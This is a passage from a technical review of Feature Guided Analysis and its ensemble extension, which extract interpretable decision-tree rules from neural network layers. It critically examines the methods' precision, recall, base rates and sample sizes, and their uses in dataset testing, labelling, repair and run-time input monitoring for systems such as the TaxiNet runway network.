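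| Lymphoma | 6 | 99.37% | 99.06–99.95% | 46.08% | 28.50–63.75% |

The averages for precision look very different, and so does the spread. In their later EFGA paper, Formica and colleagues give a standard deviation of 34.69 points for precision on TaxiNet and 0.38 points on MNIST. The "no skid" rule accounts for part of the gap. The replication study leaves it out when it reports the lowest precision on TaxiNet, on the grounds that it had too few examples, but keeps it in the average. Without it, TaxiNet's average precision rises to 83.6% and its average recall to 67.5%, and MNIST's lead in precision falls from 23 points to 16. (The MNIST average has a small problem of its own. One table gives the precision for "6 or 9" as 98.85% and another as 99.85%, and only the higher figure produces the published average. With the lower one it would be 99.56%.)

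Recall on the new datasets was no better than on TaxiNet, mainly because it was low for features that combine several classes. On MNIST, the average recall was 71.6% for single digits and 32.1% for groups of digits. On the lymphoma patches, it was 60.8% for single types and 31.4% for pairs.

Some of these group rules have lower recall than a rule for just one member of the group would have. Every 1 is an example of "1, 4 or 7", so the rule for the digit 1 is also a valid rule for the group, and its precision can only stay the same or rise. It finds 90.17% of the 1s, which make up about a third of the group, so its recall for the group would be about 30%, compared with 28.73% for the group's own rule. Similarly, the rule for CLL would find about 32% of the patches labelled "CLL or MCL", while the pair's own rule finds 28.50%. Tree learning did not produce these better rules because it chose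 thresholds to separate the whole group from everything else. An engineer who wants a rule for a mixed feature may therefore get better results by labelling the parts separately and then joining their rules. Joining rules helps in general, and in the EFGA experiments it raised average recall on MNIST to about 85%.

### What changes recall

Formica and colleagues also varied the network, its training data and the choice of features. Recall changed a lot each time, while precision stayed high.

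The MNIST experiments included two more networks: one with very small hidden dense layers (10 and 5 neurons) and LeNet-5, an older design with larger ones (120 and 84 neurons). Average recall was 60.30% for the original network, 76.41% for the one with small layers and 82.26% for LeNet-5, and average precision was between 99.55% and 99.84% for all three. On the lymphoma patches, adding ReLU and dropout after the dense layers of the first network raised average recall from 46.08% to 83.98%. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. This might make single neurons more informative or merely produce clusters that are easier to put in a box. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or how much of the improvement came from dropout rather than ReLU.

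To see how much the training data matter, Formica and colleagues used cross-validation. They cut the data into equal parts and trained one network for each part, leaving that part out. Seven versions of LeNet-5 had average recalls between 74.90% and 85.36%. Five versions of the modified lymphoma network ranged from 67.43% to 90.06%, a difference of 22.63 points. (The text puts the largest difference at 23.65 points, which is the figure for recall on the training data.)

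The replication study calls the effect of all these choices on precision negligible. That is fair for MNIST but less so for the lymphoma networks, whose average precision ranged from 97.45% to 99.73%. The share of wrong images among those the rules accept therefore ranged from 0.27% to 2.55%, a more than ninefold difference. This would matter to an engineer who needs very few false alarms or very few missed ones.

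Testing 375 groups of digits as features took about nine hours on a large computing cluster. The best group, "0 or 6", had a recall of 97.91%. Among the groups that Formica and colleagues chose in advance based on how the digits look, "0, 6, 8 or 9" did worst, with 70.73%. The published table lists only the ten best groups and the four chosen in advance, so the full range may be wider. In the discussion, Formica and colleagues find it surprising that "1, 2 or 7" is in the top ten while "1 or 2" is not, but the table has "1 or 2" in sixth place, just ahead of "1, 2 or 7".

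Formica and colleagues had to retrain LeNet-5 for the same experiment because the cluster had a different version of the software. Recall for "2 or 7" rose from 74.74% to 92.55%, and recall for "0, 6, 8 or 9" rose from 50.25% to 70.73%, although the design and the features were the same. The replication study does not discuss this change. Some of the differences between features may therefore be due to chance in a particular training run, and a low recall for circles on one network is weak evidence of how well networks in general represent circles. Engineers would have to extract and measure their rules again whenever they retrain a network.

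### Precision and how common the feature is

Precision means little without the base rate, the share of images that have the feature. If 80% of photographs contain a vehicle, a precision of 80% for "vehicle present" is worth nothing. Neither the original paper nor the replication compares precision with base rates, but the original tables give the number of extraction images with each label, so the comparison is easy to make. For YOLOv4-Tiny it looks like this, assuming that the validation images have about the same mix:

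| Rule | Base rate | Precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 69% | 70% | 1 |
| Vehicle present | 81% | 91% | 10 |
| Parked vehicle absent | 56% | 70% | 14 |
| Moving pedestrian present | 55% | 72% | 17 |
| Parked vehicle present | 44% | 71% | 27 |
| Moving pedestrian absent | 45% | 74% | 29 |
| Pedestrian absent | 31% | 77% | 46 |
| Vehicle absent | 19% | 69% | 50 |

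The "vehicle absent" rule has the lowest precision but is one of the most informative. Fewer than one in five photographs have no vehicle, compared with more than two in three of those the rule accepts. The "pedestrian present" rule has 25 conditions and respectable precision, but the photographs it accepts contain pedestrians hardly more often than photographs picked at random.

On TaxiNet, the base rate matters most for the "centre line present" rule, which has 93% precision and 100% recall. A centre line was visible in 202 of the 227 extraction images labelled for this feature, or 89%. If the held-out half had the same mix, it contained about 200 images with a line and 25 without. The rule accepted all 200, and a precision of 93% means that it also accepted about 15 of the other 25. A monitor using this rule would never reject an image with a centre line, but it would accept more than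 half of the images without one, which are the images it is meant to reject.

The rule for "shadow absent" does better. The label's base rate is 87%, so a precision of 97% cuts the error rate among accepted images from 13% to 3%. The rule for an aircraft on the line has a precision of only 13.5%, which is too low for an engineer to rely on but nearly three times what chance would give, since only 5% of the images had this label.

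The precision above 99% in the replication is far higher than base rates alone would produce. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, and each pair of lymphoma types makes up between 62% and 69% of the patches.

### Perfect scores on a few images

Another problem with the TaxiNet figures is the number of images behind them. Suppose that a rule accepts five held-out images and all five have the feature. Its measured precision is 100%. But if the rule's true error rate were e, the chance of getting five images right in a row would be (1 − e)⁵. This chance falls to 5% when

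e = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in a row exclude only error rates above 45%, so the rule could still be wrong almost half the time. For n successes in a row, this upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

The paper gives percentages, not counts, for the held-out images, but the counts can often be worked out. "Centre line absent" has 100% precision and 12% recall. If 25 held-out images had no centre line, as in the extraction half, the rule found three of them. Three successes with no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. For "shadow present", a recall of 69.23% is exactly 9/13, and the most likely count is 18 images out of 26. With no errors in 18 images, the true error rate could still be about 15%. The evidence for "position left" is stronger. Its recall of 75.22% fits 85 images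 out of 113, and 85 successes with no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5%.

For the same reason, a bad result can look worse than it is. The figures for an aircraft on the line are consistent with the rule being right on five of 37 images, when only 11 images had that label. The "no skid" rule had only three supporting images, which were unlikely to define a useful box. If no held-out images satisfied it, its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), though a table might show it as 0%. If any did, the rule was wrong on all of them.

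The MNIST rule for the digit 5 made no errors on roughly 700 test images, which puts the limit on its error rate below half a per cent. Gopinath and colleagues give three examples of Prophecy rules for MNIST that show how much the number of supporting images can matter. All three were perfect on the training data. On the test data, one for the digit 5 with 4,332 supporting images was also perfect, one for the digit 2 with 917 had a precision of 94.66%, and one with 54 had 80%. Precision fell with support, as one would expect, but the rules also differ in other ways. The rule for 2 uses on/off conditions, and the one with 54 images predicts that the network will make a mistake.

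These limits assume that the test images are independent of one another, which is doubtful for the lymphoma patches. The 442,398 patches come from only 374 images, an average of almost 1,200 per image. Patches from the same image share tissue, staining and lighting, so a thousand successes on one image may be no more evidence than a single success. If an image contributes patches to both extraction and testing, a rule could also score well by recognising the stain. A fairer test would use all the patches from an image for either extraction or testing, not both, and count errors by image as well as by patch.

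### Classes as features

Formica and colleagues conclude that their results "confirmed the maturity and the potential practical benefit of FGA". They recommend it especially where precision matters most, as in safety-critical systems. Their figures show that FGA can be reimplemented from its description and that its rules can work very well on new images. It is less clear whether the figures provide much evidence about features such as shadows. The objections that follow are inferences from the published methods and tables, and the experiments that would settle them have not been done.

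The main difficulty is that all the features in the replication are classes that the network learned to tell apart, or groups of such classes. Training a network to recognise digits makes them easy to separate in its later layers, and a tree that detects the digit 5 from those layers benefits from that separation. TaxiNet was not trained to report shadows, so a shadow rule can use only whatever information about shadows the network happens to keep.

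The groups are also defined by class labels. A picture counts as having a circle if its class is 0, 6, 8 or 9, and nobody checked what the writer actually drew. A carelessly open 6 is therefore labelled as having a circle, while a 4 with a closed top is not. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a similar feature but also included the digit 2, which some people write with a loop and others without. For the lymphomas, the pairs add no new features because there are only three types, so "CLL or FL" means the same as "not MCL".

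Rules that identify a digit can also be compared with the network's own answer. The main MNIST network is wrong on at most 4% of images, so its answer would identify a digit with precision and recall both around 96%. The FGA rules have higher precision and much lower recall, but accepting the network's answer only when its score is high would have the same effect. A useful comparison would raise the score threshold until recall falls to 60% and then measure precision. If that is also above 99%, the rules are a complicated way to measure the network's confidence. This comparison isn't possible for shadows on a runway, because TaxiNet has no output for them.

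The choice of layer does not explain the high precision. Eight of the 13 MNIST rules printed in the replication study use the network's class scores, but the other five use the 128-neuron hidden layer and have an average precision of about 99.5%. The LeNet-5 rules use only hidden layers and are just as precise. However, a hidden layer directly before the class scores already contains most of the information that determines them.

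Leaving out the misclassified images could also have made the task artificially easy. Formica and colleagues measured single rules again on the same two main networks with these images included. On MNIST, average precision was 99.72% and recall 59.55%, almost the same as before. For the lymphoma patches, precision was 99.59% and recall rose to 53.86%. Most of that rise came from the pairs, with recall for "CLL or MCL" going from 28.50% to 53.22%. A minority of difficult patches should have little effect on a rule, so this large change is another reason not to attach much meaning to the recall of a single rule.

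The filtering of the lymphoma patches, whose labels also came from a network, is harder to defend. It kept only the patches that this network classified with confidence and removed the 72,226 that were hardest for it to classify, or 14% of the total. Formica and colleagues justify the filter by the network's accuracy of 96.58%. But Janowczyk and Madabhushi classified each whole image by a vote across its patches, which can be right even when many of the patches are misclassified. If the figure refers to whole images, it is weak evidence of accuracy on single patches, some of which may contain no sign of lymphoma. The rules' precision of 99.37% therefore measures their agreement with the network on patches it classified with confidence, and it is unknown how often they would agree with a pathologist.

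The best evidence on features that are not outputs still comes from TaxiNet. Its rules for position are close to the network's own output, since the sign of the position estimate already separates left from right. The remaining features are the centre line, shadows and skid marks, which have seven rules between them. Six of these rules, all except "no skid", have a precision of at least 93%, which is better than the rules for heading. This is encouraging, but three of the six describe the usual state of the runway, with base rates between 80% and 89%, and the other three accepted only about 3, 18 and 18 held-out images. A much larger set of labelled runway pictures could easily change the result.

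The four datasets also differ in too many ways to tell why precision was so much higher in the replication. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, while TaxiNet had 30 with a shadow. The extra data, the choice of classes as features, or both may explain the gap. YOLOv4-Tiny had 2,000 extraction images and did no better than TaxiNet, but its layer was thousands of times wider. Two fairly easy experiments on MNIST would help. One is to train the trees on only 225 images, as for TaxiNet, and measure how far precision falls for ordinary digits. The other is to keep the large dataset but have people label a few thousand digits for features the network was not trained to recognize, such as a slanted stroke, a thick pen or a closed loop.

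## Combining rules to cover more inputs

On the main MNIST network, a single FGA rule finds about 60% of the images with its feature. The tree that produced the rule has other leaves for the same feature, which together contain all the training images the rule misses. After their replication study, Formica and colleagues called for a way to raise recall. In March 2026 they proposed Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis (EFGA), which keeps several rules from one tree and reports the feature when an image satisfies any of them.

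EFGA ranks the rules for a feature by their recall on the training data and adds them to the ensemble in that order. Formica and colleagues give three criteria for which rules to include. TOP(X) takes the best X rules, so TOP(1) is ordinary FGA. REC(X) adds rules until the ensemble finds more than X% of the training images with the feature. AVG takes every rule whose recall is above the average for that feature's rules. All the rules in an ensemble come from the layer with the best single rule. Another layer might have a better set of ten rules, so Formica and colleagues suggest building ensembles at every layer and comparing them.

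### Why the recalls add up

The leaves of a tree divide its input space into disjoint regions, as Weiss and Provost (2011; journal version 2003) note in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*. The paths from the root to any two leaves separate at some split, where one path requires a neuron's value to be at most a threshold t and the other requires it to be above t, so no image can satisfy both rules.

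Let P be the number of images with the feature and TPᵢ the number of them that satisfy rule i. Since no image counts twice, the recall of an ensemble of n rules is

(TP₁ + … + TPₙ) / P = TP₁/P + … + TPₙ/P

This is the sum of the rules' recalls, on both training and test data. Adding a rule therefore never lowers recall, and TOP(X) has the highest training recall of any X rules from the tree. If all the leaves are pure, the training recalls of the "present" rules sum to 100%, so in a tree with 50 such rules, AVG keeps those with training recall above 2%.

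The ensemble's precision is instead the average of the rules' precisions, weighted by the number of images each rule accepts.

Rules from different trees or layers can accept the same image, so for two such rules we have to subtract the overlap:

recall of the pair = R₁ + R₂ − R₁₂

R₁₂ is the share of images with the feature that satisfy both rules. Two rules with a recall of 60% each could together cover anywhere from 60% to 100% of the images with the feature. Ranking by recall is less useful for choosing rules to combine, because the two rules with the highest recall may cover almost the same images.

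### Two rules worked through

Formica and colleagues illustrate EFGA with 7,203 images, 4,000 of which have the feature. The first rule covers 2,900 of them, and a second rule from the same tree covers the other 1,100.

| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 2,900 | 31 | 98.94% | 72.5% |
| Second rule | 1,100 | 221 | 83.27% | 27.5% |
| Either rule | 4,000 | 252 | 94.07% | 100% |

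The second rule is less reliable than the combined precision suggests. One in six of the images it adds does not have the feature.

The correct way to write the ensemble is

(pre₁ or pre₂) ⇒ post

Formica and colleagues mostly write it as "(pre₁ ⇒ post) or (pre₂ ⇒ post)" and mistakenly say in a footnote that the two forms are equivalent. No image satisfies both preconditions, so at least one of the two implications is always true, and this second form holds for every image and every postcondition. For example, the first rule's 31 false positives satisfy pre₁ but lack the feature, so they violate the correct form. They still satisfy the second form because they do not satisfy pre₂, which makes pre₂ ⇒ post true.

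The mistake does not affect the published results, because Formica and colleagues count true and false positives using the correct form. It would matter if an engineer gave the second form to a solver, because the solver could prove it regardless of what the network did.

### What ten rules add

Formica and colleagues chose TOP(10) for their main comparison with FGA. The table gives average results on test images.

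| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, TOP(10) | Precision, one rule | Precision, TOP(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, main network | 59.55% | 85.31% | 99.72% | 98.83% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 53.86% | 84.68% | 99.59% | 98.91% |
| Lymphoma, with ReLU and dropout | 88.84% | 98.72% | 99.63% | 98.24% |

The losses in precision are 0.89, 0.69 and 1.39 points. Formica and colleagues call the first two negligible and the third small, which is reasonable for sorting a dataset. For a safety check, the share of accepted images that lack the feature is a more useful measure. This share roughly quadruples on MNIST, from 0.28% to 1.17%, and rises nearly fivefold on the second lymphoma network.

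Recall rose most for groups of digits. Average recall for the four groups went from 34% to 79%, while for single digits it went from 70% to 88%. The largest gain was for "1, 4 or 7", from 28.11% to 85.41%. One would expect this if the digits in a group form separate clusters, like the tigers and zebras.

Joining the single-digit rules covers such groups with fewer rules. The best single rules for 0, 6, 8 and 9 have recalls of 85.51%, 74.74%, 54.83% and 56.79%. If the four digits are equally common, joining these rules would find about 68% of the digits with a circle, with a precision of at least 99.3%. The recalls can be combined even though the rules come from different trees, because no image shows two digits. Ten rules from the group's own tree find 70.93%, with a precision of 98.41%. For the other three groups, TOP(10) finds clearly more images than the two or three single-digit rules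 would, but uses several times as many rules.

Formica and colleagues also compared EFGA on the main MNIST network with single FGA rules on LeNet-5, where FGA works better. Average recall was almost the same, at 85.31% for EFGA and 85.54% for FGA, although it differed by up to 19 points for individual features. EFGA's precision was 0.66 points lower. Combining ten rules can thus make up for a network whose single rules cover little, which is helpful because an engineer usually has to analyse the network already in use.

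### Why later rules are less reliable

Each rule that EFGA adds is based on no more training images than the one before it. In *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) pointed out that rules based on few examples are often wrong and are hard to remove without making the other rules worse.

*A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (Weiss and Hirsh, 2000) measured the problem on 30 datasets. Its trees kept splitting until every leaf was pure, as the trees in the EFGA experiments did. A tree trained on the Vote dataset had 50 leaves, 45 of which held fewer than ten training examples each. Leaves with at most four examples produced 5.1% of the correct answers on test data but 73% of the errors. Across the 30 datasets, errors were most concentrated in small leaves when the overall error rate was low, as it is for MNIST and the lymphoma patches.

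The worst result in the EFGA experiments is for the CLL patches on the second lymphoma network. Compared with the single rule, the ensemble raised recall from 97.76% to 99.88% but lowered precision from 99.57% to 93.51%. We calculate from these figures that, for every 1,000 CLL patches, the extra rules found about 21 that the first rule had missed and wrongly accepted about 65 patches of other types. Only about a quarter of the patches they added were therefore CLL, which is lower than the share of CLL patches in the whole dataset, about 31%.

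These extra rules covered about 6% of the CLL patches in the training data, probably several thousand. But five or six of the original microscope images would supply that many patches, so the rules may reflect peculiarities of a few images. If so, counting the images that supported each rule, rather than the patches, would have revealed the problem earlier.

Pruning is the usual remedy for small leaves. It merges them into larger ones, and in Weiss and Hirsh's experiments it reduced the average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%. However, a merged leaf normally contains both labels, and FGA discards such leaves.

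The Laplace estimate is a less strict way to rank leaves, and Weiss and Provost recommend it when there are few examples. For a leaf with n examples, k of which have the feature, it estimates the precision as (k + 1) / (n + 2). A pure leaf with three examples scores 4/5, or 80%. The impure leaf from the replication study, in which 66 of 69 images have the feature, scores 67/71, or 94%, so it ranks above any pure leaf with fewer than 16 images. An engineer could also use the estimate to decide when to stop adding rules. Dropping a weak rule is easier in EFGA than in a full classifier, because the images that the rule covered can go without a verdict.

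### Coverage and length

Formica and colleagues measure the length of an ensemble by adding up the conditions in all its rules. On the main MNIST network, the average length was 19.79 conditions for TOP(1), just under 200 for TOP(10) and 779.71 for REC(95). REC(95) had the highest recall, finding about 92% of the test images with the feature, with a precision of about 97.4%. Its 95% threshold applies to the training data. Moving from TOP(1) to TOP(10) added about 180 conditions and raised recall by 26 points, while moving from TOP(10) to REC(95) added about 580 more and raised it by fewer than seven.

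High recall took far fewer conditions on the second lymphoma network. A single rule had 4.5 conditions on average, and REC(95) reached a recall of 96.44% with 11.33 conditions, while TOP(10) needed 55.33 to reach 98.72%. REC(95) seems the better choice here because it stops once a few rules have covered nearly all the inputs, whereas TOP(10) keeps adding rules like the ones that did badly on CLL.

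Formica and colleagues plot each setting's recall and precision to find the settings that no other setting beats on both. On MNIST, they report that REC(80) had higher recall and precision than REC(90). Unless the two ensembles came from different trees, the claim about recall contradicts their theorem, since REC(90) contains every rule in REC(80).

Adding up conditions somewhat overstates the length, because rules from one tree share the conditions near its root. Some conditions may also be unnecessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) showed that paths in decision trees very often include conditions that make no difference to the answer, even when the tree is as small as possible. Izza and colleagues conclude that we should not regard decision trees as interpretable if being interpretable means giving short explanations.

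For example, suppose a tree first splits on neuron A at 2, then splits both halves on neuron B at 5, and has the feature present wherever B is at most 5. It gives two rules:

A ≤ 2 and B ≤ 5 ⇒ feature present

A > 2 and B ≤ 5 ⇒ feature present

The condition on A is redundant in both rules, and B ≤ 5 alone is enough. Izza and colleagues' algorithms find and remove such conditions in negligible time. In a tree with only pure leaves, removing them cannot reduce a rule's precision on the training data, and it can increase the rule's recall because the shorter rule may cover several leaves. This would be an easy improvement to both FGA and EFGA. However, the shortened rules can overlap, and these two become identical, so the combined recall of several rules may be less than the sum of their individual recalls.

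### The whole tree and other baselines

If every leaf is pure, an image satisfies one of the "present" rules exactly when the tree classifies it as having the feature, so joining all of these rules reproduces the whole tree. EFGA therefore lets an engineer choose how many rules to join, from a single readable path to a complete classifier that may be too long to read.

On the second lymphoma network, TOP(10) had 100% training recall for all six features, so it had used every "present" rule, and its test results are those of the full trees. The published results for the other two networks do not include the full tree. It would be the most informative baseline, since it requires no extra training and its recall must be at least as high as that of any ensemble taken from it. It is not known how much precision it would lose.

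Earlier work has also used the full tree. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) treats each hidden layer as a classifier with its own decision tree, kept small enough to read. A full tree is also faster to evaluate than a list of rules, because each image follows only one path. When Gopinath and colleagues switched Prophecy from a list of rules to the full tree, the time needed to check new images fell by about 70% on average.

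A linear probe, the kind of classifier behind a CAV, would be another good baseline. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a careful way to train one: rescaling each activation using its mean and standard deviation on the training set, repeating the training ten times, and reporting the average test accuracy and its spread. A probe on the 128-neuron layer of the MNIST network needs only 128 weights and a threshold, while REC(95) has 780 conditions. Moving the threshold trades recall for precision, as it does for the network's own score, so one could set the probe's recall to 85% and compare its precision with that of TOP(10).

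Like a rule, a probe can detect the wrong feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers rarely question directions learned from labels but often scrutinise those found without them. If a probe matched EFGA's accuracy, the main reason to prefer EFGA would be that a person can read its first few rules, though a solver would have to check every box in the ensemble.

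## Testing, debugging and monitoring with feature rules

FGA's developers suggested using feature rules to find gaps in a dataset, label new images, explain errors and reject unsuitable inputs while a network is running. None of these uses needs a solver, but a weak rule does more harm in some than in others. An engineer looking for more pictures of shadows can accept a rule that misses a third of them, whereas a monitor that misses a third of the dangerous inputs may be worse than no monitor if people rely on it.

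### Gaps in the data

The simplest check is to count how many images have each value of each feature. FGA's developers did this for the 450 TaxiNet images they had labelled, out of a test set of 2,000. Every image showed a cloudy day with good visibility, and the only objects on the runway were its lights. TaxiNet's average error on the test set therefore does not show how it would perform at night, in fog or with a bird on the runway. If the 450 images were a random sample, the whole test set probably contains no more than about a dozen night-time images.

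The developers told the domain experts which kinds of image to add. This advice may be the most immediately useful result of the case study, but people produced it by looking at the images, without using any rules. Rules can extend the count to unlabelled images, but only for features that vary among the labelled ones, so they would not have shown that night images were missing.

The rules could help more with finding rare combinations of features. About 13% of the labelled TaxiNet images had a shadow and about 11% had no visible centre line. If the two are independent, only about six of the 450 images had both. An engineer could apply both rules to a larger set to find more, but on held-out images the rules found only 69% of the shadows and 12% of the missing lines. If their misses are also independent, together they would find about 8% of the images with both.

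One can try to correct such a count for the rule's errors:

true number ≈ images accepted × precision / recall

The correction works poorly when recall is low and uncertain. The rule for a missing centre line accepted 79 of the 2,000 test images. Its held-out precision was 100% and its held-out recall 12%, so the formula estimates that 658 images, about a third of the test set, have no centre line. The labelled sample suggests about 220. That estimate is more reliable, because the recall figure is based on about three images out of 25.

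### Labelling new images

A rule learned from a few hundred labelled images can be used to label thousands more. FGA's developers labelled the 2,000 TaxiNet test images with their two centre-line rules and looked at some of the images to judge how accurate the labels were, but did not publish an error rate.

The held-out images allow a rough estimate of the labelling errors. If the rule for presence has a precision of 93%, about 130 of its 1,822 labels are wrong, and more images without a centre line are labelled "present" than "absent". A person could check the other 178 images by hand, then check a random sample of the 1,822 to estimate how many errors remain.

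A less demanding use of a rule is to search for images with a particular feature. Suppose an engineer wants more images with shadows and has 10,000 unlabelled runway pictures, 13% of which contain a shadow. A rule with 69% recall and high precision would return about 900 pictures, and a person could check those instead of all 10,000. The risk is that the returned pictures resemble the ones used to learn the rule. The 400 or so shadow pictures it misses are likely to include faint or oddly shaped shadows, which may be the most useful ones for training the network.

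### Comparing errors by feature

To look for the causes of TaxiNet's errors, FGA's developers split the images by feature and compared the groups. For each group, they calculated the average error and the share of images on which the network's error exceeded the tolerance of one metre or five degrees. TaxiNet did poorly on images with a shadow or dark skid marks, often exceeding the tolerance in both groups. It also did poorly when the centre line was missing.

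The centre line result is easy to explain because the network's task is to estimate the aircraft's position relative to that line. The other two gaps are harder to interpret. Whether the nose's shadow appears in an image depends on the sun's position relative to the aircraft, so images with the shadow may have a different mix of headings from those without it.

The mix of headings could matter a great deal. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, classed TaxiNet's heading estimates as left, straight or right. The network chose the correct class for 95.7% of the images in which the aircraft was heading left, but only 51.6% of those in which it was heading right. They suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

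Now suppose that shadows have no effect at all, but that 80% of the shadow images show an aircraft heading right and 20% one heading left, with the proportions reversed for images without a shadow. The error rates would be

with a shadow: 0.8 × 48.4% + 0.2 × 4.3% ≈ 39.6%

without a shadow: 0.2 × 48.4% + 0.8 × 4.3% ≈ 13.1%

The network would be wrong three times as often on shadow images, and retraining it on more of them might not help. Comparing only images with the same heading would remove heading as a confounder. But only about 60 of the 450 labelled images have a shadow, so the groups would soon become very small.

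In a simulator, an engineer can test the effect of a mark more cleanly by adding it to a runway and changing nothing else. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, researchers superimposed a tyre mark on the runway and varied its position and appearance. The effect on TaxiNet was negligible, so they dropped the mark from their experiments. This result makes it more plausible that dark skid marks merely tend to occur in pictures that are difficult for other reasons. It does not refute the finding about dark skid marks, however, because the two teams may have used different versions of the network and different kinds of mark.

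In 2019, Edward Kim, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Seshia took the use of simulated pictures further by explaining an object detector's failures in terms of the parameters of generated scenes. Each scene's exact parameter values are known, so nobody has to label it, and an engineer can vary one parameter while holding the others fixed. However, the explanations apply to synthetic pictures, and someone still has to check whether the same failures occur in photographs.

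"Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks" also gives examples of rules that combine features to predict whether the network's output will be correct. One predicts a correct output when the centre line is visible, there is no shadow and the aircraft is on the line. Another predicts an incorrect output when the rule for a visible centre line does not hold and the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading away. The paper does not explain how these rules were generated. Such rules would be easy to read, but each extra feature leaves fewer images to test them on.

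### Starting from the errors

An engineer who does not know which features to label can begin with the failures. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues did this in *Case Study*, before FGA existed, on a runway network with the same design as TaxiNet. They used Prophecy to learn on/off patterns for outputs inside and outside the tolerance, then looked for what the images matching each pattern had in common. From 13,885 images they got 396 patterns for correct outputs and 418 for incorrect ones, each with a support of at least ten. On 2,777 test images, the best patterns for incorrect outputs had a precision above 70%.

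"Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks for Verification and Testing" uses heatmaps to show what a pattern detects. A heatmap for one image may highlight details peculiar to that image, so the paper averages heatmaps over all the images that satisfy the pattern. An average over 236 images highlighted only a very small part of the picture, because the aircraft moves between images and the same feature appears in different places. Averaging over shorter runs of consecutive frames worked better.

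For one pattern of large position errors, the heatmap from one run highlighted a blue line on the ground, which Kadron and colleagues think probably interfered with the estimate. Nothing stood out in the heatmap from a second run, and they concluded that the network had no distinct feature to use. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses. Removing the blue line in the simulator and rerunning the network would test the first one directly.

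This approach can reveal problems that nobody thought to label, such as a blue line, whereas FGA can only connect errors with features that someone has already named. But one pattern can cover several unrelated problems, as may have happened here, and a person has to decide what the images share.

### Measuring how much a test suite covers

Engineers measure how much of a conventional program their tests exercise, for example by counting the lines that run. The best-known equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that a test suite has full neuron coverage if every hidden neuron has a positive value for at least one input.

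Full coverage is often too easy to achieve. In the invented table of eight runway images used earlier, neurons A and B are positive for every image, so any single image gives full coverage. Researchers have since proposed stricter metrics, such as neuron boundary coverage, which measures whether the tests push each activation above and below certain bounds. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of these metrics, along with a more complex criterion adapted from conventional software, and describes DNNCov, a tool that calculates them. But a low score on any of them only shows that certain neurons have not taken certain values, which an engineer cannot easily turn into a list of images to collect.

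Usman and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring coverage with Prophecy rules instead. According to Gopinath and colleagues, the metric evaluates how diverse a test suite is, how well it detects defects and how sensitive it is to different input scenarios. A simple version would be the share of rules that at least one test satisfies. The small tree gave two rules, one for shadows and one for their absence. Images 1 to 3 satisfy only the second, so a suite of these three images has full neuron coverage but only 50% rule coverage. When the rules stand for named features, the engineer can also see which tests to add, in this case an image with a shadow.

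Images 1 and 4 are enough for full rule coverage, but they don't test the region that contains images 7 and 8, because that region's leaf is impure and gives no rule. This region deserves more tests than the others because the tree failed to separate shadow from no shadow there. One remedy would be to count every leaf, pure or not. Even then, if the rules came only from daytime images, a suite could reach 100% coverage without any night images.

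Usman and colleagues also use rules to supply the expected answers for unlabelled tests. If an image satisfies a rule for the digit 5 but the network classifies it as a 3, either the rule or the network is wrong, and a person should look at the image. This works only with rules that the network sometimes violates. If a solver has proved that the network classifies every input satisfying the rule as a 5, the rule cannot expose any mistakes.

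### Repairing a network

To fix a fault linked to a feature, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks for Verification and Testing* proposes retraining the network on more images with that feature, using rules to find those images. NNrepair, an earlier tool by Usman and colleagues (2021), changes a few weights directly. It uses Prophecy rules for correct behaviour to specify what the repaired network should do.

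The tool identifies suspicious neurons and connections, then adds an unknown change δ to their weights. It runs the network on examples of correct and incorrect behaviour and records how the suspicious neurons' values depend on δ. It then turns the rules into constraints on those values and uses a solver to search for a δ that satisfies them all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule for correctly recognised 5s requires neuron N to exceed 2, but N is only 1.6 for a 5 that the network misclassifies. If the suspicious connection carries an activation of 0.8, changing its weight by δ changes N to 1.6 + 0.8δ, so δ must be greater than 0.5. The repair should also preserve the correct answer for a 3. For this input, N is 0.5, the connection carries 0.5, and the rule for 3s requires N to be at most 1. The constraint is 0.5 + 0.5δ ≤ 1, so δ can be at most 1. Any δ above 0.5 and up to 1 satisfies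 both constraints.

The solver guarantees the constraints only for the examples it was given, but the new weight affects every other image too. The specification is also narrower than correct behaviour, because a rule describes only one cluster of correctly recognised 5s. Pushing an unusual 5 into that cluster may require a larger change than the network needs. An engineer should therefore test a repaired network on images not used in the repair.

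### Guarding the operating conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate. FGA's developers argue that a visible centre line is part of TaxiNet's domain, and that FGA's rules could serve as a run-time monitor. They describe one version that accepts only images satisfying the rule for "present", and another that rejects only images satisfying the rule for "absent" and so also accepts images that satisfy neither rule.

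| Version | Test images rejected, out of 2,000 | Held-out images without a line that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only if "present" holds | 178 | about 15 of 25 |
| Reject only if "absent" holds | 79 | about 22 of 25 |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Formica and colleagues reprint, assuming the held-out half had the same mix as the extraction half. On these figures, neither version of the monitor would keep the network within its safe zone, although the developers write that it would. The first version is stricter, but some of the images it rejects probably do have a centre line, because the rule missed 8% of such images in the extraction data.

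### Guarding against the network's own errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a different guard for TaxiNet. Its rules predict when the network's estimate of position or heading will be outside the tolerance, without referring to any human-understandable feature. If an image satisfies one of these rules, the system ignores it and takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, it aborts or switches to a safe mode.

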